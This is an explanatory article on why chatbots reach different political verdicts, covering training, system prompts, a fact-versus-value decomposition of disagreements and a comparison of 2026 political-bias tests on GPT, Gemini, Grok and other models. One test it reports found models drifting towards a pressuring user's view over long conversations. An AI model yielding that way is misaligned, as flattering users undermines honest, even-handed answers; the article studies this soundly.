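# Why Language Models Reach Different Political Judgements: Facts, Values and Training

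## How a language model comes to give a political answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and people ask them political questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on the Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% include a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Chatbots from different companies, and sometimes two from the same company, can answer the same contested question differently.

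Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether the city should cap rent increases at 3% a year. One answers no, because landlords would sell flats or stop repairing them and fewer homes would come up for rent, so the cap would help current tenants but hurt people still looking for a home. The other answers yes, because a cap would let families stay near their jobs and schools, and that security is worth having even if somewhat fewer new homes are built. An informed person might give either answer. Each is a political judgement, meaning a verdict on a contested public question, such as whether a government should adopt a policy or which candidate is better.

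The two models may start from different factual premises, which are claims about how things are or what a policy would cause. Perhaps the first predicts that the city would lose a fifth of its rental homes, and the second predicts almost no loss. But the models might also predict the same loss and still reach different verdicts, because the second gives more weight to the security of sitting tenants. A value weight is how much a consideration counts in a model's verdict. A third chatbot might respond to the same question by setting out the case for each side without choosing one. That reply reveals little about the third model's premises or weights, because it follows from an answering rule, which is a learned or written rule on whether to take a side, present several sides or refuse.

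Language models can differ in their factual premises, in the weight they give to different values, and in their rules for answering. It is hard to tell how much each of these contributes to the differences between models' political answers, and what in the making of a model changes each one. Following one reply from the user's keyboard to the screen helps show why.

### What the model reads

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model produces a verdict on rent caps this way too. The program has no fixed step where it looks up facts in one file and values in another. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same model may oppose a cap in one reply and take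 no position in another.

The user's wording is part of the text that the model continues. "Rent control", "tenant protection" and "limits on what owners may charge" can describe the same policy, but writers use these phrases alongside different arguments, so a loaded phrase can make one side's arguments more likely to appear in the answer. Earlier messages also affect the answer, as do notes from past chats if the product keeps them.

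A language model often receives instructions that the user never sees, placed before the user's message. These instructions, called the system prompt, come from the model's developer or from a business that uses the model. If a tenants' charity and a landlords' association built chatbots on the same model, a one-line instruction in each system prompt to answer from the members' point of view might be enough to make the chatbots give opposite answers to the same question.

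Since such instructions can clash with what the user wants, developers rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an order in which the company's own rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, and then those from users. Businesses and users cannot override some of the company's rules, mostly those about serious harm. Other rules are defaults. Objectivity is a fairly firm default, which a business or user can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The company revised its rules in October 2026, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and notes that the ranking stayed fundamentally the same.

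### What training has left in it

Two models can read an identical question under an identical system prompt and still answer differently, because they come to it with different training.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer gathers a huge collection of text and has the model predict it token by token, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch to make the right continuation slightly more probable. On rent caps, the collection might include economics papers, tenants' leaflets, council minutes and many forum arguments. A model that predicts all of these well has picked up what economists tend to conclude and how a tenants' organiser argues. It has no settled opinion at this point, and will continue a landlord's newspaper column as the landlord and a tenants' leaflet as the organiser. The choice of text can influence the model politically, through what the developer collects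 and discards, which languages the text is in, and how often one claim appears relative to its rival.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a model that imitates text into an assistant with a fairly consistent manner. In the usual first step, people or other models write good replies to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. If the examples on policy questions always give both sides, the model will tend to do the same, even on policies the examples never mentioned. Whoever writes the example reply about rent caps therefore has some influence over how the model answers questions about immigration.

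Then come ratings. A rater reads two or more answers to the same question and marks which is better. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any new answer a score. In the usual design the scores have an exact meaning. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

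1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will choose either one is 50%. An answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one with a three-point lead has about a 95% chance. The developer fits the reward model so that these predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

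The score is a single number, which matters for political questions because raters can mark down the same answer for different reasons. One rater may mark down the answer in favour of rent caps because it gets the housing figures wrong, another because they dislike its priorities, and a third, who accepts the content, because they think a chatbot shouldn't give opinions. Unless the developer also asks for reasons, the reward model learns only from the ratings, and all three objections push the assistant the same way. Raters who share a political leaning can pass it on to the assistant in this way without anyone intending it.

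Models can also rate answers, usually by comparing them with written rules. Using a model removes the effect of a human rater's mood, but the rules still need interpreting. OpenAI once had people rank four answers to each prompt by their own preference, and had a model rank the same four by the company's rules. The company cautioned that the ranking would depend on which model did it, because the rules leave gaps, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. An AI rater's ratings may therefore reflect the political views of the people who rated its own answers.

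A specification is a developer's written rules for how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, partly by having Claude create training data from it. A specification influences the model mostly through such data and ratings. Its writers make political choices, such as which questions to treat as still open, and those choices influence the model too.

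A specification is good evidence of what a developer wants but weaker evidence of what its model will do, because training can fail to produce the behaviour it describes. According to OpenAI, training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with the October 2026 revision, the company again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

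### Looking things up, and taking a side

Pretraining ends on some date, and the city's rents will have changed since then. Many chatbots therefore use retrieval. While preparing the answer, the model writes a search query, a search engine runs it, and the software adds the resulting pages to the model's input. A model that would have repeated a ten-year-old finding from its training data may now give this month's figure, but it may also repeat claims that a lobby group has pushed to the top of the results. The pages also depend on the wording of the query, since "rent control failures" and "rent control effects" will return different ones.

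Finally, developers write rules about whether a reply should take a side at all. Under the Model Spec of October 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI's model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, want Claude by default to refrain from volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude should give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. It should also stay accurate on politically sensitive topics, which means not blurring established facts for the sake of balance. Businesses that build on Claude may change these defaults within limits.

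Two models with the same rule for answering political questions could still respond differently because they interpret a question differently. One might treat "Should my city cap rents?" as a request for its verdict, and the other as a request for help in reaching one's own. A model can also learn a rule that nobody wrote. If raters have consistently preferred cautious replies about elections and frank ones about housing, the model will have learned to answer that way, whatever its specification contains.

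An answer's stance is the side it takes. Everyone can see the stance, but it can have many possible causes. The yes to rent caps might come from an optimistic forecast picked up in pretraining, from raters who rent their homes, from a page the model had just read, or from a line in the charity's system prompt.

### Three complaints in one word

In public debate, people mostly ignore these histories and ask whether the chatbot is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", and Anthropic was publicising its efforts to train Claude for "political even-handedness". People on every side of such disputes use the word "bias" for at least three different complaints.

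A chatbot may get a fact wrong. If it says that rents in the city fell last year when they rose, anyone with the figures can show the mistake. The chatbot may make many such mistakes that help the same party, but each can be corrected with the right figure.

The chatbot may instead weigh values differently from the person complaining. It could get every figure right and still back the rent cap because it puts the security of present tenants above the chances of people who want to move in. A landlord will call that slanted, though a tenant may think it decent. Neither rent statistics nor better engineering can settle that disagreement. As OpenAI says of its own models, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". The answer will reflect somebody's priorities, and people disagree about whose those should be.

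The complaint may also be about when a chatbot takes a position. A chatbot that endorses rent caps whenever a user asks, but says only that "there are many views" on tax cuts, leans to one side even if each reply is accurate and defensible on its own. Detecting this almost always requires comparing replies across many questions.

A developer who confuses the complaints may choose the wrong fix. Training the model to decline more often in response to complaints of bias will quieten the critics but may leave the wrong rent figure uncorrected. Correcting facts will not help the landlord, who objected to the weighting.

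A disagreement between two models does not by itself show that either is biased or wrong. The evidence on what a 3% cap would do in a particular city may be thin enough for two careful forecasters to differ. The weights the models give to competing values may both lie within the range that reasonable citizens hold. The models may also have had different system prompts or read different search results, in which case the comparison covers more than the models themselves. Calling an answer biased means measuring it against a standard, such as the truth, the spread of public opinion, or equal treatment of the two sides, and a second chatbot's answer is not such a standard. Agreement between models does not show that they are right either, because two developers who pretrain on much the same web pages may end up with models that repeat the same error in the same confident tone.

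## Separating disagreement about facts from disagreement about values

People use the word "disagreement" for two different things, which the philosopher C. L. Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, called disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who name different causes for the same illness disagree in belief, and at most one of them is right. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude, and they can't both have their way even though neither is mistaken.

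Most public disputes involve disagreement about both facts and values. In Stevenson's main example, a union representative says a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company's representative says it ought not. They disagree in attitude, because one favours the rise and the other opposes it. They may also disagree in belief, perhaps about how far living costs have risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Stevenson thought the attitudes dominate such an argument, because they determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union can agree and still demand the rise, because that fact gives nobody a reason to change sides. Once the company agrees to pay, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two still disagree about them. If they settle every factual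 question and the company still refuses, the dispute continues.

The company may, however, oppose a wage rise because it expects to go bankrupt, so its opposition alone doesn't reveal its values. Stevenson noted that attitudes often depend on beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. If a better forecast would end the company's opposition, that opposition comes from a factual premise. Any opposition that would remain after full agreement on the facts comes, at least in simple cases, from value weights. Claims about other people's attitudes are also factual. A chatbot that advises against a tax because most voters would reject it is predicting voters' attitudes, and a poll could prove it wrong.

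Stevenson's definition needs a small adjustment to fit chatbots. It requires that neither party be content to leave the other's view alone, and two chatbots that have never exchanged a word don't meet that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes having a disagreement, which is an activity, from being in a state of disagreement, which requires only conflicting beliefs or attitudes. Language models can be in that state. A model also doesn't need feelings about wages for the distinction between facts and values to apply, because its value weight for jobs can describe how far its verdict moves when the expected number of jobs changes.

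### Ends or means

Stevenson thought it logically possible for people to agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do, because they might differ in temperament, early training or social status. He declined to say how likely this was.

Political scientists disagree about how much political disagreement is over facts and how much is over values. Some argue that on the issues citizens rank as most important, most citizens want the same results but differ over which policies would deliver them. Part of the evidence comes from conditional surveys, which ask whether people would support a policy if they believed it would cause a specific harm. If a supporter says no, their support depended on the belief that the policy would not cause that harm.

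If that position is right, many people misunderstand their own disagreements. Someone who finds the facts obvious, and doesn't realise that opponents dispute them, will conclude that the opponents want something different. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, Chambers, Baron and Inman found, in one study on abortion and another on national politics, that partisans tended to exaggerate how far they differed from the other side, especially about the values central to their own side. A user who complains that a chatbot has the wrong values may likewise be mistaking a different forecast for a difference in values.

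Sniderman's *Political Realism* (2023) takes the opposite position, that a clash of liberal and conservative values explains why American politics is so fierce. It draws partly on a 1982 study in which 87% of liberal community leaders scored high on an index of support for civil liberties, against 35% of conservative ones. Among ordinary citizens, the figures were 66% and 23%. A gap this large makes it hard to argue that ordinary voters have no consistent outlook. But the study shows that people who call themselves liberal take liberal positions without quite showing that their values are the reason. Liberals and conservatives may also disagree about how much harm a radical speaker would do. Values probably also matter a great deal on civil liberties in particular, so both positions could be right about different issues. Jung and Clifford's *Varieties of Values* (2024), a study of 21 values,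 found that disagreement was most divisive over the values people regard as moral.

One objection to the idea that people mainly disagree about means is that they may adopt the beliefs that suit their values. Someone who dislikes the state setting wages has a motive to welcome a study that finds heavy job losses and to look for flaws in one that finds none. A conditional survey would classify this person's opposition as factual because it depends on the forecast of job losses, but would not show that the person's values had influenced which forecast they believed. Sniderman warns against using this explanation too freely. Liberals who back the Democrats on civil liberties because the Democrats are the more liberal party have understood their choice, and there is no need to assume they are fooling themselves.

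A language model could end up with the same pairing of beliefs and values without any motive. In its training text, writers who want a higher minimum wage probably tend to predict smaller job losses than writers who oppose it do. A model that leans towards one group's priorities may also pick up that group's forecasts.

### Splitting a gap between two verdicts

The simplest way to combine facts and values in one judgement is to list the outcomes that matter, forecast how far the policy would change each one, multiply each forecast by the weight of that outcome, and add up the results:

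verdict = (weight 1 × expected outcome 1) + (weight 2 × expected outcome 2) + …

A positive total means support for the policy, and a negative total means opposition. The sum only describes how a difference in facts or values would affect a verdict.

In an example with invented numbers, two models judge a proposal to raise the minimum wage. They consider only two outcomes, the incomes of low-paid workers and the number of jobs, and score both on the same points scale. Model A predicts +6 for incomes and −2 for jobs, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Its overall score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = +2, so it supports the rise. Model B predicts +4 for incomes and −6 for jobs, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Its overall score is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2, so it opposes the rise. Their overall scores differ by 4 points.

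To see how much of the gap comes from each source, give one model's forecasts to the other model's weights.

| | A's weights (0.5, 0.5) | B's weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecasts (+6, −2) | +2 | +1.2 |
| B's forecasts (+4, −6) | −1 | −2 |

Replacing A's forecasts with B's lowers A's verdict from +2 to −1, so facts account for 3 points of the disagreement. Replacing A's weights as well lowers it to −2, so values account for 1 more point. Replacing the weights first lowers the verdict from +2 to +1.2, and then replacing the forecasts lowers it to −2. In this order, values account for 0.8 points and facts for 3.2.

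The two routes give slightly different answers because a gloomier jobs forecast lowers a verdict more when the model gives jobs more weight. Neither route is better justified, so the natural solution is to average their results, which attributes 3.1 points of the gap to facts and 0.9 to values. A quicker way to get the figure for facts is to multiply each difference in forecast by the average of the two models' weights and add the results: 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.1.

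In the table, both sets of weights lead to support with A's forecasts and to opposition with B's. Anyone who recorded only yes or no would therefore conclude that the whole disagreement was factual, although almost a quarter of the gap comes from values.

### Why the verdict does not reveal its source

That calculation required both models' forecasts and weights, but a tester often has only the verdicts. Suppose a tester knows only that a model scored the proposal at −2. The model could be B. It could also make the same forecasts as A, +6 and −2, but put all its weight on jobs, since weights of 0 and 1 also give −2. Or it could have A's weights but forecast job losses of 10 points instead of 2, because 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) is also −2. Its disagreement with A could therefore come entirely from values, entirely from facts, or from a mixture of the two.

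If the tester knew a model's forecasts, its verdicts on enough different policies would reveal its weights. Without the forecasts, asking about more policies helps less, because the verdicts always have another, absurd explanation. They could come from a model whose weights favour lower incomes for poor workers and fewer jobs, and whose forecasts are the reverse of B's for every policy. Reversing the sign of every weight and every forecast leaves each product unchanged, so this model would give the same verdict as B on every policy.

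Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied how a machine might infer what people want from what they do. They described a person as a reward function, which records how much the person wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's reasoning, good or bad. Even if the machine has a complete and accurate description of how the person would act in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no set of wants. The consequences could be severe, because whatever the machine then does on the person's behalf, some possible reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

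Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, at least if one measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program in any reasonable programming language. A person who wants the opposite of what a sensible person wants, and plans against those wants, takes about as long to describe as the sensible person. Some silly explanations are even shorter, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. The chatbot equivalent would be a trained habit of opposing minimum-wage rises without forecasting or weighing their effects. This answering rule could look just like a conviction from outside.

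Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can work out what others want because they share assumptions about what counts as irrational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Their theorem is about formal agents, not political opinions, but the same problem applies to both. Anyone who wants to separate a model's factual beliefs from its values has to assume something, for instance that the forecasts it states are the ones its verdict depends on. Stating the assumption openly is better because critics can then challenge it.

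### Reading the reasons instead

Chatbots usually explain their judgements, so another approach is to classify the parts of the explanation. The most developed attempt, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), studied people instead, analysing arguments about the risks of AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It used language models to break each argument into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and evaluations of what is desirable. It then looked for places where an optimist's argument contradicted a pessimist's, and marked each conflict as a root, which does not depend on another conflict, or a derivative, which would disappear if someone settled the root.

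Values accounted for 11% of the root conflicts over whether AI threatens human survival and fewer than 7% of those over whether it threatens jobs. Nearly all the rest were about facts, in a broad sense that includes forecasts and causes, and few of these were about the present. On jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half. If political disputes between chatbots are similar, checking statements about the present would miss most of the factual disagreement.

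In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, a third of the conflicts were over evaluations, though the sample was too small to show that this share was higher than the mix of premises would predict. One guest reported that chatbots reduce loneliness. Another didn't contest the measurements, but doubted whether comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure.

Koçak and colleagues also noticed that people who seem to be on opposite sides often don't contradict each other. On companions, only about a quarter of the pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion directly conflicted. Two chatbots that seem to disagree may also have answered different questions, which is worth checking before asking why they disagree.

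This count relies partly on inference, because speakers left more than 40% of their evaluations unstated and the language models had to fill them in. But when two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, neither had any reservation about 196 of them. A separate project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced the dispute over AI risk to forecasts and causal models. These results are decent support for the general pattern, but a count of conflicts doesn't measure their effect. Ten disagreements about small facts may affect a verdict less than one disagreement about whether jobs matter more than incomes. The method also covers the reasons people give in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. The same caution applies to chatbots, which can produce a fluent justification for almost any position.

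*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that holds an argument's stated premises fixed and has a language model judge the argument from up to three political worldviews at a time. The six available worldviews include libertarian, communist and religious-conservative ones. The tool then sorts the differences between the judgements into conflicting values, different definitions, different assumptions, and shared values ranked differently. For example, given an argument for a universal basic income, the model criticises compulsory redistribution from the libertarian worldview and approves of the safety net from the social-democratic one.

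The tool fixes the stated facts in advance, which makes values look important. But the worldviews can differ in their empirical assumptions about how the world works, so a libertarian verdict from the tool may rest partly on libertarian predictions. The worldview profiles are also rough. Three philosophy students rated how much various themes matter to each worldview, and their ratings differed by at least 5 points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases. Stieger and colleagues tested whether users found the explanations clear and useful, but left their correctness for later work.

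### What the simple sum leaves out

Both schemes have a category for definitions, which the formula lacks. Two models may agree that a law would stop employers from paying less than a certain wage but disagree about whether it reduces freedom. In *TruthSplit*, the libertarian profile defines freedom as the absence of coercion and the social-democratic one defines it as the capability to flourish. The choice of definition matters because people already think well of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stevenson's idea of a persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word a new meaning but keeps its favourable associations. Someone who says that "true" culture means imagination and not good grammar wants listeners to admire different people. A chatbot that defines "real freedom" as having enough to live on has already moved some way towards a verdict, without making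 a forecast or stating a priority.

Value judgements can also affect numerical estimates. Peter, in *The blurred line between facts and values*, warns that they enter claims that look factual, in politics and at the edges of science. The jobs forecast in the example depends on what counts as a job. If two models both predict that employers will cut everyone's hours by a tenth and dismiss nobody, one might report no job losses and the other a serious loss of work. The formula would attribute this difference to facts, even though the models agree about what employers will do.

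The verdict also depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose model A had also included shop prices, scored the expected effect at −5, and given all three outcomes equal weight. Its verdict would have been (6 − 2 − 5) ÷ 3, or about −0.3, so it would have opposed the rise, even though its other forecasts were unchanged and incomes and jobs still counted equally. Leaving prices out has the same effect on the verdict as giving them a weight of zero. But a reminder about prices would probably change the answer of a model that had omitted them by mistake, while it would not affect a model that gives them zero weight.

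Two models can even agree on everything in the sum and still give different answers, if one requires more evidence before it supports changing the law. Suppose one supports any proposal that scores above zero, while the other requires at least +3 because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. At +2, only the first supports the proposal. As de Ridder notes in *Deep Disagreements and Political Polarization* (2021), people in an ordinary disagreement share both values and standards for weighing evidence. When they don't, more evidence may not resolve the disagreement. A higher threshold is probably closer to a value than to a fact, since it reflects how bad one thinks it is to act wrongly compared with failing to act, but it isn't a weight on incomes or jobs.

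Some values don't allow trade-offs. A strict libertarian might hold that the state has no right to forbid a wage that a worker and an employer have both accepted, whatever the effect on incomes. An ordinary weight can't represent this value, because a large enough gain in incomes would outweigh it. The profiles in *TruthSplit* have a separate entry for such "red lines". A tester can look for one by raising the promised gains step by step. A model that trades values off will eventually change its answer. One that never does may have a red line, or it may be following an answering rule against taking sides.

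The most serious problem, which political scientists have also raised about people, is that the formula treats forecasts and weights as separate when one may have shaped the other. Suppose that model B predicts heavy job losses only because its training favoured writers who put jobs first. The 3.1 points are still factual in the sense that better forecasts would close most of the gap. But they began as a difference in values, so a developer who corrected this forecast might find the same slant in the next one.

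### Three tests

An example from Stevenson suggests how to separate beliefs from values. A chess expert opens weakly against a beginner, perhaps thinking the move is strong, or perhaps to be kind. The move alone doesn't reveal which. One can still imagine changing either the expert's beliefs or the expert's wish to win while keeping the other the same. With people this is mostly a thought experiment, but a tester can put the same question to a language model thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

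One test is to give both models the same facts. If models A and B both accept A's forecasts, their verdicts are +2 and +1.2, and the remaining gap of 0.8 points comes from values. If both accept B's forecasts, the remaining gap is 1 point. Giving them the same article may not be enough, because they can draw different conclusions from it. It is safer to state the outcome, as a conditional survey does, by asking each model to assume that the rise adds a given amount to incomes and eliminates a given number of jobs, and then to say whether to adopt it. A model may still rely on what it learned in training, so the tester should ask it afterwards what it expects to happen under the stated assumptions. Any remaining gap may also reflect differences in definitions, thresholds and answering rules, as well as values.

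Alternatively, the tester can give both models the same values and let the facts differ, as a study of chatbots and a Japanese election in effect does. The two models in the example score +2 and −1 with A's weights, and +1.2 and −2 with B's, so they disagree in both cases. The wording of the instruction matters a great deal, because "Answer as a libertarian" may give the model libertarian forecasts as well as libertarian priorities, as happens with the worldview profiles in *TruthSplit*. "Treat a one-point gain in incomes as exactly worth a one-point loss of jobs" is clumsier but much less likely to change the model's forecasts.

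In the most demanding test, the tester asks a model about facts and values separately, then checks whether its answers together predict its verdict. In one conversation, the tester asks how the minimum wage rise would affect incomes and jobs. In another, without mentioning the minimum wage, the tester asks how large a gain in incomes would make up for a given loss of jobs. Researchers have several methods for measuring such weights, though it is hard to do. The tester then multiplies each estimated effect by its weight, adds the results, and compares the total with the verdict the model gives when asked directly. Each step must be repeated many times because a model's answers vary.

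A match between the rebuilt verdict and the real one is encouraging but not conclusive, because several combinations of forecasts and weights would produce it. The estimates should also predict the model's verdicts in new cases. If model A gives incomes and jobs equal weight, and the tester fixes the income gain at +6, its support should disappear when the expected job loss reaches 6 points. If it still supports the rise at a loss of 8, the estimated weights are wrong.

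A mismatch can be just as informative. Suppose a model's forecasts and the weights it gives to outcomes add up to clear support for the rise, but it opposes the rise whenever a user asks. It may have a red line or a high burden of proof, or it may be counting an outcome that the tester left out. If it gives no verdict, the most likely explanation is an answering rule. The tester could then insist on a yes or no, but ordinary users might never see the answer the model gives under pressure.

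## How far models differ, and how much depends on the test

OpenAI's models look neutral in one recent test and firmly left-leaning in another. Google's look the most balanced in one of those tests and the least neutral in a third. Some of this variation comes from changes between model versions, but much of it is probably due to what the testers asked the models to do.

### Six models and a Swedish election

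Before Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 policy proposals, such as a tax on meat or prison sentences for children. Most of the proposals came from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and gave each model three versions of every combination. One version took no position on the proposal, one called it a good idea and one called it a bad idea. The models produced about 148,000 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each text from +2 (argues only for the proposal) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (argues only against it), and marked refusals separately.

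When the prompt gave no direction, the May 2026 version of GPT wrote balanced texts at least half the time on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok 4.3 did so on 9, and on 50 it argued only in favour at least half the time. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral fell in between and were very similar to one another.

GPT differed from those four mainly in the strength of its positions. Its texts leaned towards much the same proposals as the other models' texts, but with more hedging. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with the other models' scores, close to the 0.79 to 0.82 for the four, but were the furthest from the others in size. Correlation measures how closely the patterns of scores match, regardless of their strength. If one model scores +2, +1 and −1 on three issues and another scores +1, +0.5 and −0.5, the correlation is perfect, although the second model's scores are half as strong.

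Grok's pattern was different, with an average correlation of 0.63. On introducing a third legal gender it scored −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act it scored +1.92, while the others averaged +0.79. Grok took the more conservative side both times, opposing the first proposal and supporting the second. These two results are better evidence of a conservative leaning than Grok's high scores for tough measures on crime and migration, such as immediate deportation for minor offences (+1.43 against +0.63). Grok often argued for whatever proposal it was given, which alone could have raised those scores.

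The other five models also tended to support whatever was proposed. On average they wrote in favour of a third legal gender and also in favour of repealing the existing gender reform, which is hard to read as a political outlook. The prompts may have encouraged this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already favours one side. When the prompt explicitly asked for a case for or against, all six models usually argued the side requested.

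Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the study as showing that the models favoured no single party and usually ended up towards the middle of Swedish politics. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance between parties remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The quizzes also coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote balanced texts on every issue would be closest to the party with the least emphatic answers, regardless of its policies.

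An average near zero can also hide many one-sided texts. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts mainly or only in favour, 25 balanced ones and 37 mainly or only against, and refused three times. Each prompt ran once, with randomness in word choice set to its minimum, so most of this spread probably comes from differences between the writing tasks. Someone who asked for a speech could have received the opposite argument to someone who asked for a summary.

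### The same developers in other tests

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of the models behind several chatbots (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper asked them more than two dozen questions about American politics and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, such as support for higher taxes on the wealthy and for abolishing the electoral college. It gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies this model as GPT-5.5 and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

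The company Vetto tested models' neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which another model played a user who kept pressuring them. It ranked Grok 4.3 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last of five models.

| Developer | Swedish writing tasks (Bruinsma and colleagues) | 30-word answers (Schaul) | Long conversations (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, May 2026 version: mostly balanced on 77 of 107 issues | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | GPT-5.5: passed 34% of scenarios |
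| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: mostly balanced on 43 of 107 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: both sides in 93% of answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: passed 30% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: mostly balanced on 9 of 107 | Grok: more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more left-leaning than right-leaning ones | Grok 4.3: passed 72% |

The tests used different versions of some models. "Gemini" means Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Swedish study and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other two. A developer can change a model's answering rule between versions, so a result for one version may not apply to the next.

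The tasks differed too. An essay has room for opposing arguments, while a 30-word answer may have room for only one side. Anthropic made this objection to the Post's test, noting that Claude usually has more space to add context. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. It may instead reveal what a model leaves out first. The Swedish study also used a different language and different political issues, so there are too many differences between the two tests to tell which mattered most.

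Finally, each test scored something different. The Post counted an answer as left-leaning if it contained only left-leaning positions, even if everything in it was accurate. In Vetto's conversations, models most often failed by drifting towards the user's view under pressure. A model could give a balanced answer in a single reply and still drift by the twentieth message. The Post's rankings and Vetto's could therefore both be right about the behaviour they measured.

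OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. The Post had used its own system prompt and reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software. The public chatbots may have had different instructions. But the Post asked every question five times and found the balance of left- and right-leaning arguments fairly stable, so random variation is unlikely to explain an 80% figure.

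Even models built to be conservative can get opposite results on different tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on a think tank's test of seven chatbots with two political quizzes. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question. In the Post's later test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok had moved to the right on one of the quizzes Brookings reported, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gab and xAI may have updated their models between the Brookings and Post tests, but that can't explain why Grok's results differed between two quizzes in the same study.

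### Wording, language and layout

Many early studies gave models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, and forced them to pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) showed that the results were very different when models could answer openly, and that they also depended on how the tester forced the choice.

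Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how much such details matter. They gave 300 versions of the quiz to each of eight publicly downloadable models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, varying the language, instructions, answer labels, order of the options and other details. The quiz gives two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

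Language was among the largest influences. Switching between the 14 languages often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The models mostly kept the same relative positions when told to play different political roles. Debevc and colleagues therefore doubt that the models reason from a separate political culture in each language. Changes in translation and word associations are a simpler explanation.

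The order of the answer options can create a false political position. A model that always picks the first option will answer "strongly disagree" to all 62 statements in the standard layout. The quiz then places it at about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks distinctly authoritarian even though the model has ignored every statement. If the tester also runs the quiz with the order reversed and averages the results, the model lands at the centre, where it can be mistaken for a moderate. The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre, and its answers pointed left or libertarian no more often than chance.

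The larger models did respond to the statements, and most leaned left and libertarian. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers leaned that way. When told to answer as a centrist, it chose far fewer "strongly" options, but the direction of its answers hardly changed. A tester who looked only at the strength of its answers could mistake the milder answers for a change of position.

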